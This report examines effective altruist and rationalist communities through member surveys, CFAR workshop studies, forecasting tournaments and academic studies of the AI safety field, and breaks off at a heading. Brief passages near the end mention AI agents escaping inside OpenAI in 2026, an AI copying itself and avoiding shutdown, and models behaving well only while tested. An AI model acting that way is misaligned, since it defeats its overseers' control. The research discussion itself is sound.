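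The organiser also had a rule of acting as if you do not know which theory is true when nobody can test the question yet. For example, nobody knows whether a person is the information in a brain or the physical process that runs in it. The organiser therefore preferred freezing the brain as a way to survive death, because it might preserve both, over methods that save only the information. Someone who applied this rule to superintelligence would not assume that it will kill everyone, but would not build it on the assumption that it won't.

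## Surveys of members: background, hierarchy and reasons for dissatisfaction

The charge of elitism partly concerns the thousands of members who are not well-known writers, and both communities survey them. The figures on members' backgrounds are fairly reliable, but those on how many feel looked down on are much less so.

### Who answers the surveys

The numbers that journalists quote about effective altruists come from *EA Survey 2024* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation inside the movement. Forlini mistakenly credits the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, the website where the results appeared. In a fundraising appeal, *2024 version of the EA Survey*, Rethink Priorities said it had run the survey since 2014 and that the EA Infrastructure Fund had already covered half the cost of the new one.

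Anyone could take the 2024 EA Survey by following a link in the forum post *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, and 2,078 people took part. There is no membership list, so nobody can check how well the respondents represent other members. Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed members are underrepresented.

About 40 percent fewer people answered the survey than in 2022, which makes trends hard to interpret. For example, the share of respondents on the centre-left rose, but one reader calculated that their number had fallen by about 300. The drop in responses does not prove that the movement was shrinking. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 percent more people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025.

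The rationalists are harder to count. *2022 Survey Results* shows that the number of people answering the LessWrong census fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020, then rose to 186. A later census reached more than 550 people, half of them under 30. The largest recent survey near the community is of readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog Scott Alexander started after Slate Star Codex. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents. Readers of the blog are not necessarily rationalists, but nearly half of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong census had also taken that year's survey of Alexander's readers.

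### Their background

*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares Alexander's readers with Americans who took the General Social Survey, a long-running study of the US population. The table also includes effective altruists.

| | EA Survey, 2024 | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | General Social Survey, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 68.8% | 87.8% | 44.6% |
| White | 75% | 86.8% | 70.3% |
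| Mean age | 32.4 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Students | 23.3% | 10.6% | 2.7% |

The comparison is rough. Its author, who also runs the LessWrong census, warns that AI wrote much of the code. Women make up 55.4 percent of the American sample, more than their share of the US population, so the author probably did not weight the answers to match it. Some of Alexander's readers also live outside the United States. But these problems could not account for a gap of 43 percentage points in the share of men.

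Alexander's readers are also far better educated. About 88 percent have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 36 percent of the Americans, and half have a graduate or professional degree. Income might measure privilege more directly, but the author distrusted the American figures because they showed nobody earning more than $200,000.

Among the effective altruists surveyed, 1,652 named a university they had attended. Almost 30 percent of them had been to one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80 percent to one in the top 200. Oxford came up most often, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. Even if none of the other 426 respondents went to a top-25 university, the share for the whole sample would be about 24 percent. Rethink Priorities points out that the movement has done much of its recruiting at these universities, so the figure partly reflects where it recruited.

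Graduates of the same age, or AI researchers in general, would be a fairer comparison for either community than the general population, since a quarter of the American sample is retired. Computer science is a mostly male subject, so effective altruism could easily have a higher share of men than the country but a lower share than the field it recruits from. The imbalance would then reflect who studies computing more than how effective altruists treat women, but neither survey establishes whether this is the case.

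People who joined effective altruism recently are less likely to be male or white than people who joined early. This might mean that recruitment has broadened, or that women join at the same rate as before but leave sooner than men, so that fewer remain in the early cohorts. These explanations have opposite implications for how welcoming the movement is. The overall share of men fell from 75.9 percent in 2014 to 67.9 percent in 2018 and has hardly changed since, while the white share fell from 88.5 percent in 2017 to 75 percent.

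Both groups are well to the left of where some critics place them. Seventy percent of effective altruists lean left, 4.5 percent lean right and 7.3 percent are libertarians. Among Alexander's readers, 65 percent side with the Democrats and 7.4 percent view Donald Trump favourably, up from 4.3 percent a year earlier. Carrico had expected rich donors to strengthen a reactionary wing. The surveys show no sign of this among ordinary members, but they cannot rule out that donors and leaders think differently.

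Together, these figures are good evidence that members come from a privileged minority, but no evidence that members want a gifted few to make decisions or that a small group does make them.

### What members dislike

The 2020 EA Survey included an open question about what, if anything, people personally disliked about effective altruism. About a quarter of the sample, 540 people, answered it. Their most common complaints were elitism, a lack of diversity, and a lack of interest in the causes the movement prioritizes. The other three quarters may have had no complaints, or may have skipped the question because it required a written answer.

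The number of people who complained of elitism depends on what counts as elitism. The analysts put each answer in a single category, even if it contained several complaints, and they had separate categories for "elitism", "exclusive", "hubris", "dismissive" and "high standards". One reader made a chart that grouped these under a heading about how effective altruists behave towards others. The analysts objected and reread the "high standards" comments. About 75 percent of them did not seem to be about anyone's attitude to others. Many of the writers said they did not think effective altruists looked down on anyone. They felt bad because the movement asks so much, or because everyone around them was so talented.

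Members might feel inadequate because of how they are treated or because of what the movement asks of them, and the remedies differ. If people are sneering at newcomers, they should stop. But a movement that asks its members to give away a tenth of their income and choose their careers for the good of strangers will make some of them feel inadequate even if everyone is polite.

Most respondents were fairly content with the community in 2020, rating their satisfaction at about 7.3 out of 10 on average. When shown a list of influences, such as the EA Forum or the people they had met, 57.5 percent said that none had damaged their involvement. Highly committed members were more likely than others to blame personal contacts, LessWrong or the EA Forum for such damage, but this may only be because they had spent more time with all three.

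Those answers predate the collapse of FTX. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) found in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* that members' trust in the movement's institutions had eroded since then, so the 2020 ratings are a poor guide to how members feel now.

Surveys of this kind also miss the people who have left, who probably include many of the least satisfied. Suppose that 1,000 people join a movement and 200 of them come to think it elitist. If half of those 200 leave and everybody else stays, a survey of the remaining 900 will show that 11 percent think it elitist, compared with 20 percent of everyone who joined. If the movement drove out the other 100 too, the survey figure would fall to zero.

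### A survey about elitism

Yi-Yang (2025), in *What's your experience with elitism in EA?*, tried to ask about the subject directly. Yi-Yang thought that people meant different things by "elitist" and were talking past each other, so the survey avoided asking whether the movement was elitist. It presented thirteen pairs of contrasting viewpoints as comments on the EA Forum in June 2025, and readers clicked "agree" or "disagree" on each. They could agree with both halves of a pair, or neither. Three of the pairs match the three meanings of elitism closely:

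| Meaning of elitism | Critical viewpoint | Favourable viewpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gifted few should decide | It is misguided to concentrate power among the competent | It is wise to do so |
| Members come from a privileged few | I envy other members' money and the countries they live in | I am content with my own circumstances |
| Decisions are left to a few | I worry about how concentrated money and influence are | I am happy with how concentrated they are |

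The other ten pairs cover topics such as hiring, cronyism in grants, and whether influential members tell the truth. Yi-Yang wrote all the statements, including one about feeling like an impostor among people who run ultramarathons for fun, so they are not testimony from members. A vote for a statement shows only that the voter recognised something in it.

On 18 June, twelve days before voting closed, a reader mentioned that 35 people had agreed with the first item and 56 had disagreed. The reader did not say which statement that was, and the page did not show the items in numerical order. The forum gives everyone equal weight in this kind of vote, so 38 percent of the 91 voters agreed, but all of them had chosen to open a post about elitism. Yi-Yang expected the post to attract active forum users and people with strong feelings, especially negative ones, and thought that the questions leaned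 against elitism.

People who comment on a blog may be very different from people who only read it. Judging by his comment section, Alexander thought his readers wanted the harshest possible punishments for crime. When he surveyed all his readers, 86 percent wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66 percent wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times.

Some items were also worded unclearly. Julia Wise noted that "I've seen EA organisations select people who fit in" could mean either that this had happened once, somewhere, or that it was a current habit and worse than elsewhere. Yi-Yang had meant the second. David Manheim said he would vote differently on one item's headline, about protecting influential members, and the text below it, about punishing ordinary members who dissent.

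The comments are more informative than the votes. One member had seen job applications that asked how much the applicant gave to charity, and had avoided badly paid openings that seemed to suit people with family money. Another answered that he had given away 10 percent of his income while earning about $14,000 a year and sharing a flat near San Francisco. A third replied that people earning $20,000 and $60,000 are both rich by world standards, but that giving is harder for the lower earner, particularly one with relatives to support. A fourth thought the people who felt most judged were often judging themselves.

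Stephen Robcraft, who works on how effective-altruist organisations govern themselves, thought the movement was good at setting standards and choosing whom to fund, but weak on boards of trustees. Some organisations had none, and others recruited trustees from closed networks. Asked for a realistic example of the harm this does, he described an inexperienced team that spends a year's grant and delivers nothing because nobody senior is checking on it. He also described an organisation that wastes thousands of dollars a year on forgotten software subscriptions. These failures are modest compared with the abuse of power described in the survey's harshest statements, and Robcraft said he did not worry much about abuse. But his account is better evidence than the vote that decisions are left to a few, because anyone can look up whether a charity has a board and who sits on it.

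### Recruiting from elite universities

A preference for graduates of famous universities would connect members' backgrounds to the hierarchy. *On Elitism in EA*, a 2022 forum post, defines elitism as a preference, in hiring and funding, for people from top universities and companies. It argues that this preference makes sense for some senior jobs, such as running an organisation or leading research, because the necessary skills are scarce and people who have them tend to gather there, but it advises against the preference for junior jobs. It also concedes that selecting this way can miss people with initiative or a willingness to take risks.

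One reader argued that an elite degree should matter less for senior jobs than for junior ones. Employers know almost nothing about a 21-year-old, so they can reasonably rely in part on a university's admissions decision, but by 35 an applicant has a record they can look at instead. The reader added that if people without famous degrees had no chance of senior jobs in the movement, honest advisers would tell them to work elsewhere until they had made their name. The writers replied that they did not want to keep such people out of senior posts. But another reader without an elite degree was already wary of working for an effective-altruist organisation and felt safer getting into a big technology company first, so the movement loses some recruits without ever rejecting them.

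Other readers doubted that famous universities select for ability alone. According to one, 57 percent of British students had part-time jobs but only 20 percent of Oxford students did, and Oxford is an expensive city, so they need savings or help from their families. Another pointed out that between 2014 and 2019 Harvard admitted 33 percent of applicants whose relatives had studied there, compared with 6 percent of applicants overall. Some of that gap may be due to better schooling, which also costs money.

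Careful selection matters most when people differ greatly in how much they achieve. If the best researcher in a field does ten times as much as an average one, finding that person is worth a lot of trouble. But looking at degrees is only one way to select people, and an employer can also ask applicants to do a sample of the work.

Rethink Priorities hires this way. One of its recruiters said that after screening perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs, he had noticed no link between an elite background and performance in the test tasks or the job. The reader who had defended filtering juniors by university found this surprising and asked whether anyone had analysed the data. Nobody had, because the organisation did not collect it. The recruiter then counted his colleagues and found that 13 of 41 researchers and executives (32 percent) had studied or done research at a top-25 university,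 which he admitted might undercut his point.

Whether it does depends on who applied. If a is the share of applicants from elite universities and h is their share of the people hired, then an elite applicant's chance of being hired, relative to anyone else's, is

(h / a) / ((1 − h) / (1 − a))

In the 2019 EA Survey, 22 percent of respondents who named a university had attended one in the top 20. If the same share of applicants came from elite universities, elite graduates were about 1.6 times as likely as others to get a job. If the share was 30 percent, the figure for top-25 universities in the 2024 survey, the ratio is only about 1.1. With 41 employees, a few hires either way would change the ratio considerably. His impression may be right, but confirming it would require applicants' records, which would be easy to collect.

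One reader argued that elite recruitment leaves the decision about how to help the world to the people who least need help and know least about what its problems feel like. Even a perfect test of intelligence would not solve this, because a brilliant analyst in Oxford may not know why a family in Malawi would rather have a new roof than a malaria net. When challenged to say what the movement should do, the reader suggested recruiting from the least represented communities and involving local people in deciding how to carry out programmes. The reader also wanted a wide public debate before the movement spent heavily on threats such as AI.

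### Worry about AI inside and outside the communities

Forlini reports a 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Alexander's readers were divided when he asked them about existential risk from AI in 2025: 43 percent were somewhat or extremely worried, 22 percent were neutral, and 35 percent were not very worried or not worried at all.

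The two questions differ too much to show which group worries more. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* at first seemed to show that the public was more worried, with 68 percent of Americans somewhat or extremely concerned, until its author noticed that those Americans had been asked about losing jobs. Still, the poll makes it hard to dismiss fear of AI as peculiar to young men from good universities. It doesn't show that the public likes effective altruists, since someone can think AI might kill everyone without having heard of the movement, or while objecting to its members' influence over the response.

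## Tests of whether the communities reason and forecast better than others

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that people at the Singularity Institute believed in their own rationality but had few achievements to support that belief. Researchers can partly test such beliefs by measuring whether rationality training changes how people think and by scoring their predictions.

### CFAR's studies of its own workshops

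In a 2013 appeal for donations, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran training workshops, said it hoped to create a community of people who get things done, form accurate beliefs and try to make the world better. One reader replied that such training would be valuable if randomised trials showed that it improved people's lives or their predictions.

CFAR had already run a small trial in 2012, choosing at random which of a few dozen applicants to admit and surveying everyone again a year later. Those who attended showed no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise. They did score higher on emotional stability and on "self-efficacy", or confidence in one's ability to deal with problems. But the trial measured many things, and if researchers test 40 outcomes that have not really changed, about two will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. These two results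 passed a stricter 1 percent threshold, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. CFAR also recruited a comparison group from LessWrong and was slow to publish the results. A member of that group said the delay made CFAR's later research harder to trust, and CFAR agreed that it should have shared the results sooner.

The main study, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, compared what people reported about a week before a CFAR workshop with what they reported about a year later. It had no control group, because CFAR would have had to keep willing applicants out of workshops for a year. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 (69 percent) answered the second. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move an average member of the group from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

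| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finds emotions a help, not a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solves a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

People may have improved for reasons other than the workshops, but ordinary ageing is not a good explanation, because conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year among people in their twenties. Missing answers do not explain much of the improvement either. If the 61 people who dropped out had not changed at all, the largest effect would shrink from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys pressed people from the two latest workshops until 88 percent had answered, and their average improvement was the same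 as for the whole sample.

A more serious problem is that people rated themselves. The two largest improvements were in planning projects and using one's emotions, and Keys warned that the workshops may have taught people which answers on these subjects sound good. Income, which is harder to overrate, did not change, although a year is a short time to expect a rise.

### Puzzles and calibration

The study is least informative about bias, which the training is best known for addressing. Keys tested four kinds of error, including poor calibration, a mismatch between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who is well calibrated and says "80 percent" about a hundred things will be right about eighty of them. To stop people from remembering the questions, Keys gave each one to half the group before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This made the samples so small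 that three of the errors, including poor calibration, did not show up clearly in either half. The participants may already have been unusually well calibrated, or there may have been too few of them to tell.

The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to say, because they do not know whether Anne is married. The share who got it right was 34 percent before the workshop and 43 percent afterwards. About 120 people answered in all, and Keys would have needed about 450 in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

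In the 2012 LessWrong census, 46 percent of respondents solved the same puzzle, compared with 14 percent of participants in the psychologists' study it came from. This difference does not show that reading LessWrong teaches people to reason, because people who enjoy logic puzzles are more likely to join such a site and answer its census, and some may have seen the puzzle before. A fair comparison would match members with outsiders of similar education and use questions new to both.

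A test of judgement has to reward people for telling events that will happen from those that won't, which good calibration alone does not show. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who always gives a 30 percent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones.

### Whether training against bias works

Other researchers have found that training can reduce cognitive bias, at least in the classroom. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and it is doubtful how much of the learning carries over outside the classroom.

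Few researchers have checked whether the effects of training against cognitive biases last and carry over to real life. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) identified only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after the training, and only one of those also tested whether people behaved differently in a realistic setting. That study found signs that they did, but Korteling and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to conclude that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

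PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes a good way to test whether training about bias improves decisions. Graduate students played the head of a motor-racing team who must decide whether to withdraw from a race, in a case modelled on the fatal decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told them the case was connected to their training. Because of how the courses were scheduled, some students did the case before the training and some after it, and those who had already been trained chose better. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports that high-school students taught not to see causes where there were none did better on a different kind of task six months later.

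The most encouraging result comes from an ordinary university class in critical thinking. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in the class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 people in all. The teachers introduced each rule with an easy case and a rhyme for remembering it ("If something impresses, it probably regresses"), then set harder cases for the rest of the semester. Sixteen months after the class ended, its students still did better than the others by more than 0.8 standard deviations on new questions testing four biases, such as spending more on a failing project because of the money already spent. They did no better on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The students had chosen their own courses, so those in the critical thinking class may have been keener to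 improve.

It is therefore reasonable to think that people can learn to make fewer errors of particular kinds by practising for months. CFAR's workshops lasted four or five days, and its studies do not show that they reduced such errors.

In *Comment reply* (2022), Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, offered what she called guesswork about why the organisation had made less progress than she had hoped. She suggested that CFAR had kept or dropped techniques largely according to whether its instructors found them convincing and whether students liked them and seemed to change. She thought it had paid too little attention to whether the techniques helped anyone solve difficult problems in the outside world, because checking that is slow and doesn't make anyone look impressive.

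Her main example is a technique called "internal double crux", in which people talk a question through with themselves until their gut feelings and explicit reasoning agree. Salamon took many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI was really dangerous. She meant to help them think, but she featured the technique prominently in workshops for computer scientists partly because it often persuaded people to take the danger seriously. She now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into things they already had some motive to believe. One man used it to overcome his worry that he would burn out again if he returned to AI safety work, and he burned out about a year after returning.

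Salamon had reason to present CFAR's work favourably, so her account is more credible than the same claim would be from an opponent. If instructors favoured an exercise because it convinced people that AI was dangerous, then workshop participants' belief in that danger is little evidence for it. CFAR stopped running its usual workshops in early 2020, which it later described as declaring "narrative bankruptcy" (CFAR 2025). In 2025 it began inviting people to try something new.

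### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting is a better test than a questionnaire because people cannot raise their scores by rating themselves highly. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict more accurately, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other relevant subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Participants could win money for predicting well and for writing explanations that helped others do so.

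In the tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective-altruism meet-up, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The median AI expert thought there was a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts' ties to the movement might have raised their estimates, but people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to study the subject and to go to such meet-ups. Since going to one meet-up does not make someone an effective altruist, the tournament is only an indirect test of how well the movement's members predict.

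According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, after months of argument, with prizes for being persuasive, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead the two groups to similar answers.

This result was awkward for anyone who treats good general judgement as a credential. The superforecasters had the kind of proven success Karnofsky had looked for at the Singularity Institute, but they were much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky or his colleagues.

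### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the participants did. They had stopped changing their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the four AI questions, three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability participants gave to what happened.

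| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. With the Olympiad forecasts rounded to 2 and 9 percent, the scores are

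- superforecasters: (1 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.96
- experts: (1 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.83

Someone who knew nothing about the subject and answered 50 percent each time would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly, and the experts were only slightly better. The four questions are also less independent than they look, because anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. Four correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they would be if the questions were unrelated.

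Progress since then has made these forecasts look even more cautious. AI now proves theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Another question in the tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The question is still unresolved, but 1 percent already looks much too low.

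Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, and in AI that expectation happened to be closer to the truth.

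Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those rules do well when most questions are about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to prefer a crowd's estimate to one person's.

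The institute also checked whether the most accurate short-term forecasters were more or less worried about the long term. It found almost no connection for any of the risks, so neither side of the argument about extinction can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

### Early warnings and famous misses

Members often point to successes outside any tournament. They say that the communities took AI and Covid-19 seriously before most other people did.

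The claim about AI is partly right. Both communities worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for years while many people thought the subject eccentric, and the AI of late 2026 has shown that it deserved attention. But Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology and about people writing AI line by line. A critic also recalls him saying in 2016 that he did not think general AI would come from deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that produced all of today's leading systems.

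The claim about Covid-19 is weaker. The same critic searched LessWrong and found that its first post on the virus appeared after shops in many North American cities had sold out of masks in January 2020. Posts that sounded really worried began in mid-February or later, while the New York Times had reported on 2 February that many leading infectious-disease experts thought a pandemic was likely. When someone asked on 25 February when CFAR should cancel its workshops, the top answer sensibly relied on official US guidance, so it is not an example of seeing further than the experts. Members were still ahead of much of the public, since schools and offices in the United States did not close until March. Some may have raised the alarm earlier in places the critic did not search.

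Critics have their own lists of the communities' errors. One includes Yudkowsky's suggestion in 2014 that the world was silly not to build tunnels for self-driving cars, which ignored how much tunnels cost, and an online remark that the ship stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021 had cost the world trillions of dollars, when the losses came to about $137 billion.

Lists of the communities' successful or failed predictions prove little, because both admirers and critics choose their examples after they know what happened. If 1,000 bloggers each made ten bold predictions, and each prediction had a 5 percent chance of coming true, about 500 of the 10,000 would succeed by luck alone. An admirer could compile a long list of those successes, and a critic could compile a much longer one from the roughly 9,500 failures. Similarly, someone who warns that every new virus will cause a pandemic will have given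 an early warning when one does.

A proper test of the claim about Covid-19 would require collecting every forecast that members and a comparison group, such as epidemiologists, made by the end of January 2020, and also counting false alarms about earlier outbreaks. The tournament did something similar for AI by fixing its questions in advance and counting every answer.

### From fast progress to extinction

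People who worry about AI sometimes treat its rapid progress as proof that they were right about the danger. It does support them, but only on part of the argument. If extinction would require superhuman AI, then

P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(extinction | superhuman AI)

A sceptic in 2022 might have thought there was a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that it would then kill everyone by that date. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 percent, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress convinced the sceptic that superhuman AI was certain to arrive, the estimate would rise to 2 percent. That fivefold increase would be enough to justify a lot more work on safety, but 2 percent is still far below Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent. To reach his figure, the sceptic would also have to raise the second probability, which depends on what goals such machines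 would have and whether people could control them, and scores on mathematics tests are little evidence about either.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The institute asked them to look together for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

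Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI in 2026 make that conclusion more likely but do not settle the question, because escaping once is easier than surviving without human help.

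The groups agreed more about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less extreme than extinction, such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery, the sceptics put the chance of disaster at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do terrible harm, but not this century. If so, rapid recent progress should worry them more than it would worry someone who expects people to keep powerful machines under control whenever they arrive.

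## Academic studies of the field: fieldwork, co-authorship, funding and intellectual history

The forecasting tournament did not settle whether effective altruism spreads worry about AI or attracts people who are already worried. Academics have studied the question from outside by looking at how people enter AI safety, whom they write papers with, who funds them and where their ideas came from.

### How people enter the field

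Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs, methods and standards of evidence and who influence policy through them. The term is neutral, and political scientists have also applied it to the atmospheric scientists who rightly urged governments to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

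Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began this research in 2022. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said they started with the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave money to longtermist causes. The people they found had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers. These people tended to start with blogs and then read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

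Ahmed and colleagues examined online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a reading group out of interest in the ethics of computing. The student follows the forums, uses them to choose a career, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Nearly all the student's information has come from one circle of people, although nobody has deceived the student. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, where they help shape what everyone else hears about AI. Ahmed adds that the community has its own think tanks and polling organisations, which ask the public whether AI will kill everyone and send the results to journalists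 and policymakers.

Most professions recruit in a similar way, and medical students also read the same few books. This would be a problem if people with doubts left or kept quiet, but a description of the path cannot show how often that happens. The study's result also depends on its starting point, because an effective altruist's fund supported projects that effective altruists liked. Anyone who starts with its grants will find a close-knit community of effective altruists, even if half of AI safety researchers have never met one. The study is therefore better evidence of how this part of the field works than of how much of the field it makes up.

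Prizes can also reward dissent. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on the risks of AI, although the fund itself would have decided who had done so.

Ahmed called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and said that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype". The word "hype" has aged badly, since AI has improved enormously. But anyone can check her observation that members post research on forums without peer review, and it does not depend on her opinion of AI. When somebody posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader could not find the main point, and the other two comments were about formatting and who had written it.

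### How uniform the opinions are

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff repeat a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and hold the rationalists partly responsible. They say MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford wrote most of the early influential work, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Terms the two institutes favoured, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a machine's willingness to let people correct it), are still in use.

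But the same chapter describes people who share this vocabulary and disagree about almost everything they should do. From 2015, influence moved from MIRI to people such as Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They expected AI to improve gradually and considered safety an easier problem than MIRI did. Some people in the field want to use language models to automate safety research, while others want to stop developing them until somebody has solved the safety problem. Some think OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful than their rivals, and others blame them for speeding up the AI race.

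So the agreement is mainly about which question matters. This is partly a result of selection, because someone who thinks AI is no threat has little reason to work on AI safety. It is no more surprising than cancer researchers agreeing that cancer is worth curing. But the selection makes a survey of AI safety researchers a poor way to find out whether AI is dangerous.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and meat grown from cells. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving in all three areas, and that members disagree about how far they should try to direct research. The study gives some support to the charge that the movement is changing who counts as an expert, but it also shows that members disagree about who should.

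### Written norms as a remedy

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who worried about extinction escaped academia's "baggage" by building their own institutions outside universities, but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. Campos and Schiff explain that early funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence because there were no university courses or recognised qualifications in AI safety.

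In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for conducting this research. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, but safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave or when it behaves well only because it is being tested. A 99.9 percent success rate is excellent by the usual standard, but a safety researcher cares about the other 0.1 percent. The code therefore includes measures such as independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain, along with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could use.

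To find out how far current practice falls short, Navaie checked ten papers on making AI systems safe.

| Practice | Papers that followed it |
| --- | --- |
| Discussed remaining risks or uncertainty | 90% |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 40% |
| Met the standard for transparency | 10% |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 10% |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0% |

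Ten papers is a very small sample. When none of n papers follows a practice, a common estimate of the highest plausible rate in the whole field is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 28 percent

where z is 1.96, the usual value for 95 percent confidence. So Navaie can reasonably say that the practice is not common. But a paper that announces a new result can hardly cite someone else's replication of it, because nobody else has had time to try. It would be more informative to take papers that are three years old and see whether anyone has repeated the work since. Navaie also did all the coding alone and did not check papers from other branches of AI, so the ten papers cannot show that safety researchers are less careful than their colleagues. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

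The code could catch experiments that nobody can reproduce, but it would do less about the problem Ahmed and colleagues describe, since researchers can verify every result and still study a narrow range of questions. Laboratories also have little reason to adopt the code first, because they would publish more slowly than rivals that ignore it. Navaie therefore looks for ways institutions could get everyone to adopt it together.

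### Who writes papers with whom

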